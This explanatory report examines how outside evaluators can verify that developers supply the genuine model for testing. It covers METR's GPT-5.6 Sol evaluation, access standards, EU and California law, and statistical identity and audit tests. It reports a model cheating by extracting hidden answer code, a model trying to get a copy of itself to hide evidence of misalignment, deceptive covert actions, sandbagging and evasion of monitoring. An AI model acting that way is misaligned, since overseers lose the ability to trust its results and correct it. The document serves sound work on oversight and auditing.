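The evaluation shows how much a conclusion can depend on disclosures even when the evaluator has the right model. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended on how METR treated those attempts:

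| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores from OpenAI. If OpenAI had sent selected or inaccurate scores, METR could have done little to correct them with its own measurements.

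OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. An outside test could not have found these. METR took OpenAI's candour as a good sign, partly because it showed that the company's monitoring had caught the behaviour. That seems reasonable, since a developer who wanted to mislead METR would be unlikely to disclose those incidents. But the disclosure doesn't show that OpenAI caught or shared everything. METR adds that it might worry more about a future model with fewer visible faults, because the model might have learned to evade detection, which an ordinary pre-release test couldn't rule out.

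The terms of the arrangement limit what the public can conclude from the evaluation. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. Both sides informally understood that the review was for confidential information, and METR says it changed no conclusion or takeaway because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight", though it also called the evaluation an excellent step forward.

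Such a right can mislead readers even if the developer never uses it. When METR publishes a reassuring conclusion, readers can't know what they would have seen if the conclusion had been alarming. They have to rely on METR to say that nothing was suppressed, and if something was, METR might need OpenAI's permission to explain what.

METR's record of publishing unfavorable findings makes silent suppression less likely. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, said that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Among other problems, it found that a survey about the use of Anthropic's model provided little evidence about overall risk. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the Frontier Risk Report concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue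 deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge.

Even so, METR needs the companies' cooperation. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports, and METR worked with the developer on 12 of them. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family. METR takes no payment for this work, but developers give it access and free tokens. An evaluator that publicly accused a developer of giving a false assurance could lose access to that developer's next model, so it has a reason to be cautious even if nobody threatens it.

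### What the standards ask for

Several groups have tried to set minimum terms so that evaluators don't have to negotiate them each time. The AI Evaluator Forum produced one such standard, AEF-1, in 2025. According to Charnock and colleagues, AEF-1 requires that evaluators have enough technical access to assess the characteristics under evaluation. It also recommends that they receive, where relevant, the system prompt, information about training, the developer's own test results and known vulnerabilities.

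SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, has published how it applies the standard. It tests pre-release versions that are as close as possible to the planned deployment, with the same tools, reasoning settings and safeguards. It also asks for versions without safety filters or safety training. It reports which configurations it had, for how long, and whether the access was sufficient. Developers may point out confidential business information before publication, but they may not remove unfavourable findings. If SecureBio redacts something, it tells readers whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions.

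That last rule would partly fix the weakness in METR's arrangement with OpenAI. Readers would still not see the confidential evidence, but they would know whether it changed the result. SecureBio's promise to test something "as close as possible" to the deployed version does not guarantee that the two match, though it may be the most an evaluator can promise before the developer has finished the model.

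The EU's code of practice, which companies sign voluntarily to help show that they comply with EU law, allows "appropriate" access to mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues propose an access level for each:

| | AL1, "best practice" | AL2, "state of the art" | AL3, "more innovative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Black-box, including checkpoints, helpful-only versions and chain of thought | Adds token probabilities and fine-tuning | Adds full view of internal states and custom training methods |
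| Developer's own tests | Assertions about the results | Detailed description of methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates or low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Step-changes, or when release depends on the result |

On this scale, a statement that METR's findings don't contradict OpenAI's own is the lowest level of disclosure about internal tests. At AL3, the evaluator would get the full reports and could check them for contradictions. A developer could still withhold a report, but it would have to create a consistent false record, which is harder than falsely ticking a box.

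The levels are the researchers' interpretation of the code and have no legal force. Parts of that interpretation go further than the text supports. For example, the code calls for researchers who monitor a model after its release to get the version with the fewest safeguards, and Charnock and colleagues infer that evaluators before release should probably get it too. They argue that the costs and security risks are similar in both cases. That is sensible, but a company could reasonably answer that an unreleased model is more sensitive.

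Current practice does not meet even AL1's time requirement of 20 business days. Apollo Research and AISI had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, about a quarter of that time. Charnock and colleagues think developers could provide AL2 now, and say that no outside evaluator has yet tried white-box access to a closed model.

None of the three levels requires the supplied version to match the deployed one, even though a model can change a lot in 20 business days. The developer could address this by reporting later changes and letting the evaluator rerun a small part of the test on the final version.

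### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission much stronger powers than a private evaluator has. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. Under Article 92, its AI Office can evaluate a model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if a developer intentionally or negligently gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request, or fails to provide access for an evaluation.

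These provisions cover information and access that the Commission requests. A false statement to METR would not by itself breach Article 91, though repeating it in an answer to the Commission could. The Act also doesn't expressly require the version supplied for testing to be identical to the deployed one. Article 92 refers to access to the model concerned, so a developer who secretly gave the AI Office a weakened copy would struggle to argue that it had complied. Compliance is less clear if the developer supplied an early checkpoint, a different system prompt or a stricter classifier, because it could argue that the model was still the same.

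California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, mostly requires large developers to publish information. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new frontier model, summarise their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

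SB 53 does not require developers to give outside evaluators access or commission an audit, nor does it require the tested and deployed versions to match. A developer can therefore comply by accurately reporting that outsiders tested an early checkpoint. If the developer implied that they had tested the final model, the ban on misleading statements might apply, but a prosecutor would have to show that the difference between the versions was material. This would be easy if one version had been trained to hide its knowledge of pathogens, and difficult if the versions differed only slightly in rounding.

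The simplest legal improvement would be to extend the penalty for false information to statements a developer makes to an outside evaluator, whenever the developer uses the resulting evaluation to justify a release. Lawmakers would only need to require developers to state the differences between versions accurately, without deciding which differences are acceptable.

### What a useful disclosure contains

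A product name alone doesn't identify which version of a model was tested. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that, averaged over 24 test environments, the ordinary GPT-5 took covert, deceptive actions in 2.46% of cases and the helpful-only version did so in 28.36%. Either version could appear in a summary as "GPT-5", and a reader who didn't know which one Apollo meant would have little idea how deceptive the product was.

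A useful disclosure would have at least these five parts:

1. **A version identifier.** This should point to one set of weights, and ideally include a cryptographic hash, which is a short code calculated from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. The developer should also keep a copy of the weights.
2. **Differences from the deployed version.** The developer should list any differences in weights, system prompt, precision, reasoning budget, harness and routing, and say which it expects to affect the results. If it hasn't decided on the deployed version yet, it should say so.
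3. **Training on related tests.** The developer should state whether it trained the model on the evaluator's tasks or close imitations, which could inflate a score, and whether it trained the model to avoid or fail at the subject under test, which could lower it.
4. **Active safeguards.** The evaluator needs to know which classifiers are on, what happens when one intervenes, and whether the developer has removed trained refusals. A label such as "railfree" should come with a definition.
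5. **Later changes.** The developer should report changes made during the test and between the test and release, and update the statement if it retrains the model afterwards.

Of these, the hash probably adds the most for the least effort. An evaluator who reaches the model through an interface can't confirm that the server is running the file with that hash. (Hardware attestation, a signed report from a secure processor, is meant to fill this gap.) But the hash is a record of what the developer claimed. If a regulator later obtains the deployed weights and the stored copy, it can calculate their hashes to check whether the developer told the truth. Matching hashes would rule out a change to the weights, but not to the prompt or the safeguards.

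Differing hashes are harder to interpret, because even a harmless change to the file produces a new hash. The hash therefore works best together with the second and fifth parts, where the developer explains what changed. An unexplained mismatch would then make the developer's disclosure false, whether or not anyone could show that the change made the model look safer.

The third part is complicated because the developer needs the evaluator's tasks to check for them in the training data, and the evaluator may not want to reveal them. SecureBio forbids companies to train on any part of its evaluations. It also keeps some tasks entirely private and compares a model's results on those with its results on the shared tasks. A large gap could mean that the model has seen the shared ones. This comparison is a partial check on the developer's statement. It mostly detects training that inflates scores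 on the shared tasks, since training that suppresses a whole subject would lower both scores.

### If nobody can check the statement

The obvious objection to relying on signed assurances is that a developer willing to doctor a model would also be willing to sign a false statement about it. Evaluators can test some claims, such as whether a classifier is on, but they usually can't test claims about training or about what the company's researchers know. On this view, assurances are reliable only when they come from developers who would have been honest without them.

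The reply is that people can uncover a lie later, and that the risk of this deters some liars in advance. In the simplest model, lying doesn't pay if

$$p \times C > G,$$

where *p* is the probability of exposure, *C* is the cost to the developer if that happens, and *G* is the gain from the lie. A written assurance mainly raises *C*, because it turns a vague impression into a specific false statement.

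How much a developer stands to lose if caught depends heavily on which law applies. Suppose a false assurance lets a developer avoid a delay that would cost it €100 million. A single maximum penalty of $1 million under SB 53 would not deter it even if exposure were certain. If the developer had a turnover of €20 billion and gave the same false information in response to a request from the European Commission, the maximum fine would be €600 million, so a one-in-six chance of paying it would be enough to deter the developer. Reputational damage could add to either penalty, especially if customers or governments stopped trusting the company, but Meta's experience with Maverick isn't evidence that a misleading score carries a heavy penalty.

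Exposure depends largely on how many people know. If *n* employees know about the lie and each independently has a probability *q* of reporting it, then

$$p = 1 - (1 - q)^n.$$

If *q* is 2%, the chance of exposure is 6% with three people and 33% with twenty. Only the higher chance would deter the developer facing the €600 million fine. These figures are illustrative, because colleagues share loyalties and fears and so don't decide independently. Still, the figures suggest that assurances work better against deception that needs many people, such as a special training run, than against a quiet change to a server setting.

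Legal protection for whistleblowers can raise *q*. SB 53 prohibits retaliation against employees who report a serious danger or a violation of the law, if their work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents, and it requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous internal channel. An engineer who runs the servers might not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law may still protect a report that the company broke the law. In the EU, the AI Act extends the existing whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. Employees in both places are better protected if the false assurance is itself illegal, which is another reason to extend the penalties to statements made to evaluators.

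Employees also have to know what their company promised. Someone who helped suppress a model's hacking skills, perhaps believing it was an ordinary safety measure, would see the problem only after reading the company's assurance that nobody had done so. METR published a summary of OpenAI's answers, which informed the public and also let anyone at OpenAI notice a false answer. Secrecy makes false assurances harder to catch. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved learn about its most sensitive work on unreleased models, which they discuss under codenames. Evaluators need rules like these to get access, but they can usually publish the assurances after the model's release, with trade secrets removed.

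Liability and whistleblowing can't help when the developer is honestly mistaken. If a model has learned to underperform without anyone intending it, the staff can truthfully sign a statement that they didn't suppress its abilities and know of no evidence to the contrary. They have no lie to report, and the evaluator still gets the wrong result.

The claim that the supplied and deployed versions are the same is easier to test, because it doesn't depend on what anyone at the company knew or intended. Once the developer releases the model, an evaluator who kept the answers from the original test can send the same prompts to the public version and compare the two sets of answers.

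## Comparing outputs to identify the model

Evaluators can try to identify a model themselves by comparing its answers with those of a model they trust. Most methods for this come from research on commercial hosting, where many companies rent out access to the same open-weight models. Any of these companies can save money by running a rounded copy or a cheaper model under the advertised name. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) argued that users and regulators had no rigorous way to check for this, and designed a test that costs less than a dollar per audit.

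Such a test requires little more than the ability to send prompts. The hard part for a safety evaluator is finding a trusted model to compare with.

### False accusations and power

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so two runs of the same model on the same prompt usually differ. An identity test therefore compares how often two services give each answer. Its null hypothesis is that, for every prompt in the test, the two services give each possible answer with the same probability. The evaluator rejects this hypothesis if the test's p-value falls below a threshold α, often 0.05.

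A false accusation is a rejection when the developer supplied the right model. In a sound test, the rate of false accusations is at most α. Power is the probability of a rejection when the developer supplied a particular substitute. It depends on the number of answers and on the substitute, so a test can have nearly perfect power against another company's model and hardly any against a rounded copy of the right one.

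A rejection is weaker evidence than it sounds if substitution is rare. Suppose one supplied version in a hundred is an undisclosed substitute, and the evaluator's test has 77% power and a 5% false-accusation rate. Then the probability that a rejected version really is a substitute is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.77}{0.01 \times 0.77 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 0.13,$$

so nearly seven in eight accusations would be false. An evaluator could repeat the test with fresh samples before saying anything, which would remove most accusations due to chance. It would not remove those due to an honest difference in settings, because that difference would still be there the second time.

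Failing to reject doesn't prove that the models are the same either. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on verifying AI outputs, notes that such tests only show that the outputs are statistically consistent with the reference model's distribution.

### The maximum mean discrepancy test

Gao and colleagues measure how similar answers are within each service and between the two services. A function called a kernel, *k*, gives each pair of answers to the same prompt a similarity score. If *P* is the reference model and *Q* is the service under test, the squared maximum mean discrepancy is

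$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim P}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim Q}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P,\, y' \sim Q}[k(y,y')],$$

averaged over the prompts. The first term is the expected similarity of two answers from the reference model, the second is the same for the service, and the third compares one answer from each. If *P* and *Q* are identical, the terms cancel and the discrepancy is zero.

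Take a single prompt with two possible answers. The reference model answers A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, while a substitute gives each with probability 0.5. The simplest kernel is the identity kernel, which scores 1 if two answers match exactly and 0 otherwise. Two answers from the reference model match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Two from the substitute match with probability 0.50, and so do one from each. The squared discrepancy is

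$$0.58 + 0.50 - 2 \times 0.50 = 0.08.$$

If the service sends only 10% of requests to the substitute, it answers A with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.68. The squared discrepancy falls to 0.02² + 0.02² = 0.0008, a hundredth of its value under full substitution. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, an evaluator who wants 80% power at α = 0.05 needs about 90 answers from each service to detect the full substitution and about 8,400 to detect the partial one.

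The identity kernel works badly on real text because two long answers almost never match exactly. Gao and colleagues instead count the positions where two answers have the same token (or the same character, if the service returns only text). To get a p-value, an evaluator can pool the two sets of answers, shuffle them into two new groups many times, and see how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much as the original ones.

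In simulations, the researchers collected an average of ten answers to each of 25 prompts that asked for the continuation of a Wikipedia passage. The test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as heavier rounding and hidden watermarks. It had much less power against 16-bit rounding, which providers commonly use. When the researchers compared characters instead of tokens, the test detected every swap between model families, but it detected some swaps within Meta's Llama family only about three-quarters of the time.

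The fine-tuning experiment is the most relevant to deliberate alteration. Gao and colleagues lightly fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 1,000 programming examples and then tested it on the Wikipedia prompts. The test detected the change more than half the time, even after a single pass through the examples. Training a model to do badly on one subject may therefore change its answers on others too, and an evaluator could detect this by comparing the model with an unaltered copy. But nobody in this experiment was trying to hide the change.

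Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's service for one model) in the summer of 2024. The endpoints covered four Llama models from nine companies, and the researchers used Meta's public weights as the reference. They accepted either full or 16-bit precision as honest. The test flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon's. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

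Those services have since changed, and the result did not show that 11 endpoints were running the wrong model. Perplexity's answers varied less than the reference answers, which could happen if a service ignored the requested temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The discrepancy also predicted only part of the difference in programming scores (R² = 0.39), so a flagged service wasn't necessarily less capable. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies whose endpoints all passed, but the paper discloses this and states that no tested provider saw the results before publication.

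### When only some requests go to a substitute

The toy case suggests that a provider can hide a substitute by using it rarely. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) looks for individual answers that the claimed model would hardly ever write, instead of comparing averages. Suppose the substitute in the toy case also answered C a fifth of the time, and the claimed model never did. If 10% of requests went to the substitute, 2% of answers would be C, and the chance of seeing at least one C in 200 requests would be 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%.

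Real models rarely rule out an answer completely, so API-TAIL measures how surprising each answer is under the claimed model. The evaluator runs the claimed model on the answer word by word and calculates

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}.$$

Here $s_t$ is the surprisal of token *t* (the negative logarithm of its probability), and $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the mean and variance of the surprisal under the claimed model at that point. A typical answer has a *z* near zero. Honest providers choose different temperatures and other settings, which shift the scores of all the answers together. The evaluator therefore picks the temperature that brings the average closest to zero, then counts the answers with a *z* above 3. To set the limit on that count, the evaluator runs the claimed model in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, finds the 95th percentile of the count for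 each, and uses the highest.

Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 endpoints for two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. They classified the endpoints as honest from the providers' documentation and a short probe. No endpoint had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. They then mixed in real answers from other models. With 200 requests, 10% of them answered by a substitute, the power for Qwen was:

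| Substitute for Qwen3.8-27B | Short answers, fixed settings | Long answers, default settings |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an earlier sibling | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

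For Gemma, power was at least 89% against every substitute. On the short answers, the researchers also ran an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test, calibrated on the same legitimate configurations. It had zero power against 10% substitution, as did the rank test from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026). The rank test takes one answer per prompt from the service and ranks it among answers from a local copy of the model. If the models match, every rank is equally likely. Gao and colleagues' test was at some disadvantage because it had only two answers per prompt, but it did no better in a separate run with ten.

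The bottom row of the table matters most for safety evaluation. Detection of the previous release of the same model fell from 69% to zero when a different company hosted it, and sending 400 requests instead of 200 didn't help. Evaluators often receive an earlier checkpoint of a model, which would probably be at least as close to the final version as one release is to the next.

The list of legitimate configurations also has to be complete. Qwen's developer penalises repetition on its own endpoint. When Mei and colleagues left such penalties off the list, the rate at which the test wrongly flagged that endpoint as not running Qwen rose to 26.9% on short answers.

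### Testing against every authorised configuration

*CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) centres its method on the changes an honest provider might make. It studies coding agents, products in which a model reads, edits and runs code. The provider can switch reasoning on or off, change the system prompt or use an official lower-precision copy without changing the model it sells. A test against a single reference configuration treats all of these changes as substitutions.

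More data makes false accusations more likely, because an honest service with a different system prompt has a different distribution of answers, and a good test will detect the difference with enough data. When Lu and colleagues compared honest services with only the default configuration, quadrupling the number of tasks raised the average false-accusation rate for open-weight models from 23.7% to 37.0%.

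Allowing some tolerance around the default doesn't solve the problem. For Qwen3.5-27B, three honest configurations were further from the default than three altered copies of the model. A tolerance wide enough to accept every honest configuration missed all three of those copies and caught only 26.3% of all substitutes.

CertClaim works in four steps:

1. The evaluator lists the configurations that the provider is authorised to use. Each entry fixes the sampling settings, reasoning mode, system prompt and numerical precision. Lu and colleagues took six to nine configurations per model from public documentation and common practice.
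2. The evaluator runs the genuine model in each configuration on fresh coding tasks. This shows how much the results normally vary within that configuration, so honest differences between configurations don't count against the provider.
3. The evaluator gives similar tasks to the service under test and collects several kinds of evidence. Some concern how the agent works, such as how often it runs tests and how many calls it makes. Others come from separate questions outside the coding task, such as a version of the rank test.
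4. The evaluator combines all the evidence within each configuration and rejects the provider's claim only if every configuration fails.

In the last step, a single configuration has to explain everything. For configuration *g*, let $p_g^{\text{in}}$ be the p-value from the agent's behaviour and $p_g^{(1)}, \dots, p_g^{(E)}$ those from *E* separate probes. The combined value is

$$p_g = \min\{1,\ (1+E) \times \min(p_g^{\text{in}}, p_g^{(1)}, \dots, p_g^{(E)})\},$$

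and the evaluator rejects the claim if even the largest $p_g$ is at most α. The factor 1 + *E* compensates for having several chances to find a low p-value.

Suppose there are two authorised configurations, reasoning on and reasoning off, and one probe. A substitute's behaviour fits "on" (p = 0.4) but not "off" (0.001), while its probe answers fit "off" (0.6) but not "on" (0.001). If the evaluator could match behaviour to one configuration and probe answers to the other, the substitute would pass. CertClaim instead gives each configuration a combined value of twice its smaller p-value, 2 × 0.001 = 0.002, so the evaluator rejects both. When a provider ran a heavily rounded copy of Qwen3.5-27B in an authorised configuration to disguise it, requiring both kinds of evidence to fit the same configuration raised detection from 66.7% to 100%.

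Lu and colleagues tested eight claimed models, three with open weights and five closed ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. Including the substitutes, the experiments involved 44 models and about 37,000 coding-agent runs. For Qwen3.5-27B, comparing honest services with only the default configuration produced false accusations in 68.6% of audits. Comparing the same kinds of evidence with all nine authorised configurations cut that to 1.4%. For the other seven models, the rates were 5.6% to 86.8% with one configuration and at most 7.1% with all authorised configurations. The researchers reused batches of tasks in different combinations, so the audits are not fully independent, but this can't explain such a large gap.

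The paper mainly compares methods by AUC (area under the ROC curve), the probability that a randomly chosen substitute gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen honest service. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. CertClaim averaged 0.992 over 18 combinations of model, harness and tasks, and none of the six existing methods exceeded 0.77. Five of the 18 combinations use Qwen3.5-27B, the model on which existing methods did worst. When each model is counted once, on the main set of tasks, the best existing method rises to about 0.81 and CertClaim stays at 0.99.

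The averages hide large differences between kinds of substitute:

| Method | Another model family | Same developer | Further-trained copy | Rounded copy | Blend with a sibling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' test | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Questions the model reliably gets wrong (KBF) | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| Choices between equivalent tools (AgentProv) | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
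| CertClaim | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

A score below 0.5 is worse than guessing. It means that the method rated honest services with changed settings as more suspicious than the substitutes. Every method had trouble detecting the mildest blends, which average the weights of the claimed model with those of a related one.

A method with a high AUC can still lead evaluators to accuse honest services, because AUC doesn't depend on where the threshold is set. On GPT-5.6 Sol, Gao and colleagues' test had a perfect AUC of 1, but at its normal threshold it flagged 30.6% of honest services.

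CertClaim caught only half the cases in which a provider sent 30% of GPT-5.6 Sol's calls to the much smaller GPT-5.4 Mini, and quadrupling the number of tasks didn't help. Lu and colleagues also prove that adding configurations to the authorised list can lower, but never raise, the best detection rate any such test could achieve. In a safety evaluation, the developer would probably write much of that list and could leave room for a weakened version by listing enough configurations.

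### The missing reference

All of these tests need outputs from a model the evaluator knows is genuine. Anyone can download an open-weight model to use as the reference. API-TAIL and the rank test by Zhu and colleagues need the model's weights, so an evaluator can't use either test on a closed model. For closed models, CertClaim takes its reference from the developer's service. That makes sense when a customer suspects a reseller, because the developer has no reason to help the reseller cheat.

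Before a closed model is released, evaluators can get reference outputs only from its developer, the party under scrutiny. If the developer has trained a copy of the model to fail at biology and uses that copy to produce both the test answers and the reference answers, every method above will report a match.

Even the published results for closed models depend partly on labels that nobody has checked. Lu and colleagues reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models through a commercial gateway, and they acknowledge that a gateway's label doesn't establish which model is behind it. They cite a DeepSeek notice that requests for V4 Flash temporarily went to V4.1 Flash. The near-perfect scores for closed models therefore show that CertClaim can tell the gateway's labels apart, but not quite that it can identify the models.

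Without a trusted reference, an evaluator can still test whether the model has changed. Gao and colleagues point out that an earlier sample from the same service can serve as the reference. An evaluator could send a few dozen fixed prompts at the start of an evaluation and repeat them every day. If the later outputs failed the test, that would indicate that the developer had changed something during the evaluation, and the evaluator could then ask which runs the change affected. A developer who supplied the same altered model throughout would still pass.

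Two outside evaluators who believe they have the same checkpoint could also compare the outputs they receive, if their confidentiality agreements allow it. This would catch a developer who gave a weaker version to only one of them.

Another approach is to have a trusted auditor create the reference before deployment, as Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*. To register a model, the auditor secretly chooses a set of words and trains a small add-on that makes the model use them slightly more often in the reasoning summaries shown to users. The auditor later counts those words to check which registered model wrote the summaries.

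The method reliably detected swaps between models of different families and sizes, but it requires the provider's cooperation. The marked words also appear only in the summary, so a different model could have written the answer. Zhang and colleagues say that tracing the answer itself would require either a further link between the summary and the answer or proof from the provider's systems, possibly using secure hardware. Registration also doesn't establish that the developer brought the auditor its fully trained model with nothing suppressed.

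### Repeating the prompts after release

Once the model is released publicly, the evaluator can compare its answers with those saved during the original test. During that test, the evaluator should save the settings and, going by Gao and colleagues' results, about ten answers to each of 25 or more prompts. The prompts should include ordinary ones that no classifier would block, since comparing only refusals would mostly compare safeguards.

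The evaluator can also use CertClaim's main idea by running the public version with different system prompts, reasoning settings and temperatures, and checking whether any one combination explains all the saved answers. That would prevent many false alarms, but only those caused by settings that the developer lets customers change.

If no combination fits, the evaluator has good evidence that the tested and public versions differ, but not of why. Two more weeks of ordinary training could produce the same result as removing a deliberate handicap. Such a test would probably have correctly found a difference between AISI's two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, even though no deception was involved. The result is most useful if the developer has assured the evaluator in writing that nothing has changed since the test, because the developer would then have to explain a mismatch by naming a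 specific prompt, classifier or update.

If the saved answers match, a complete swap for an unrelated model becomes very unlikely. Smaller differences remain possible, especially an earlier checkpoint or a substitute that handles only a few requests. The comparison also can't detect a model that sandbags in both places, or a more capable version that only the developer's staff use.

A helpful-only version is harder to check by comparing its outputs with the public version's, because the two differ by design and a sensitive enough test will always find a difference. An evaluator could instead test whether both versions come from the same original model. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test for this that needs only the models' outputs and relies on similarities that usually survive fine-tuning. It could expose an unrelated model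 presented as the helpful-only version. But a copy that the developer had trained to do badly on evaluations would probably pass, because it would also come from the right original.

Evaluators care more about whether the public version can do something dangerous that the tested version apparently couldn't. Gao and colleagues' formula can address this with a different kernel. If the kernel depends only on whether each answer is correct, the test ignores changes in wording and detects a difference in accuracy. An evaluator could use it on difficult but permitted tasks close to the dangerous ones, such as ordinary laboratory planning or finding bugs in the user's own code. If the public version did much better than the tested one, that would be a reason to investigate, whatever the cause. Evaluators still couldn't test many of the dangerous tasks directly, because the public version's classifiers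 would block them, and customers would already have the model by the time anyone saw the result.

Repeating the prompts also assumes that the developer treats them like any others. The developer will have the original prompts in its logs and could send exact repeats to the version it supplied for the test. Lu and colleagues simulated a similar evasion. When a provider recognised half of the separate probe questions and had the genuine model answer them, detection of a heavily rounded copy fell from 100% to 15%. A simple text classifier they trained on ten leaked audits detected at least 99.6% of audits made from invented coding tasks, while wrongly flagging 1% of real requests. It detected at most 1.1% of audits made from real bug reports from the same projects as other users' requests, which is no better than chance.

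## Hiding the test questions from the developer

A developer who wants to give an evaluator special answers must first recognise the evaluator's questions. Evaluators can make this hard by asking questions that look like ordinary use, as Lu and colleagues did with real bug reports, or by hiding which answers they will read.

Official auditors are often at a disadvantage because current practice requires them to notify a company in advance, according to *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025). A company that knows the questions can fix only what the auditor will see. Meta did this with Japanese regulators' searches for scam advertisements, according to a Reuters report cited in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026).

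Most of the theory concerns fairness audits of models that give yes-or-no answers, for example to loan applications. A common measure is demographic parity, which compares how often two groups get a positive answer. The gap is

$$d = P(h(X) = 1 \mid A = 1) - P(h(X) = 1 \mid A = 0),$$

where *h*(*X*) is the model's answer to application *X* and *A* is the applicant's group. If a lender approves 60% of one group and 50% of the other, the gap is 0.10. The lender passes if the gap is no larger than a tolerance ε. Safety evaluators measure other things, but they also often reduce many answers to a rate and compare it with a threshold.

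### Switching models after the audit

*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) considers a company that answers honestly during an audit and changes its model afterwards. The new model has to give the same answers to the audited questions, because the auditor could ask them again. The company can change its answers to all other questions.

A random sample gives little protection against this. Suppose one group has 200 applicants, and the auditor asks about 100 of them and finds that the model approves 50. At the time, 50% is a fair estimate of the group's approval rate. But the company can then approve or refuse all of the other 100, so the group's rate could be anywhere between 25% and 75%.

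Yan and Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof if every model that fits the recorded answers has a gap within a chosen error of the auditor's estimate. Auditors can sometimes achieve this with few questions if they know what type of model the company uses. Suppose a lender approves everyone above some income, and the auditor has a list of 1,000 applicants ranked by income. The auditor can find the cutoff in ten questions by asking about the middle applicant and halving the remaining range each time. Any later change to the cutoff that affected someone on the list would contradict one of the ten answers.

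This works because a model with a single cutoff is so inflexible. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proved that if a model can fit any set of answers, no way of choosing the questions beats random sampling. The range of gaps still open to the company after the audit is

$$2 - (s_1 + s_0),$$

where $s_1$ and $s_0$ are the shares of each group that the auditor asked about. An auditor who asks about 10% of each group leaves a range of 1.8, out of a possible 2.

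A company can also pick a type of model that is hard to audit, usually with little loss of accuracy. In tests with four types of model on three datasets, choosing the most manipulable settings reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point in all but two cases, both on a dataset of only 395 students. The researchers concluded that regulators need more than black-box access.

Language models are far more flexible than the models in those tests. A developer wouldn't even have to retrain one, since its server could recognise repeated questions and return stored answers. A changed answer also doesn't prove that the developer switched models, because answers can vary even at a temperature of 0, as Willison notes.

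### Canaries

Godinot and Le Merrer's team assumed that the company answers honestly during the audit itself. If the company might falsify answers, the auditor can include canaries, which are test questions whose true answers the auditor already knows, so that a false answer to one reveals the deception.

The canaries have to stay secret. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that if a company knows which answers the auditor would find plausible, it can always choose answers that look both fair and honest. Public benchmarks with published answers are therefore a poor source of canaries.

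If the company falsifies *m* of *n* answers, the probability that *k* canaries expose it is

$$P(\text{detection}) = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{qm}{n}\right)^k.$$

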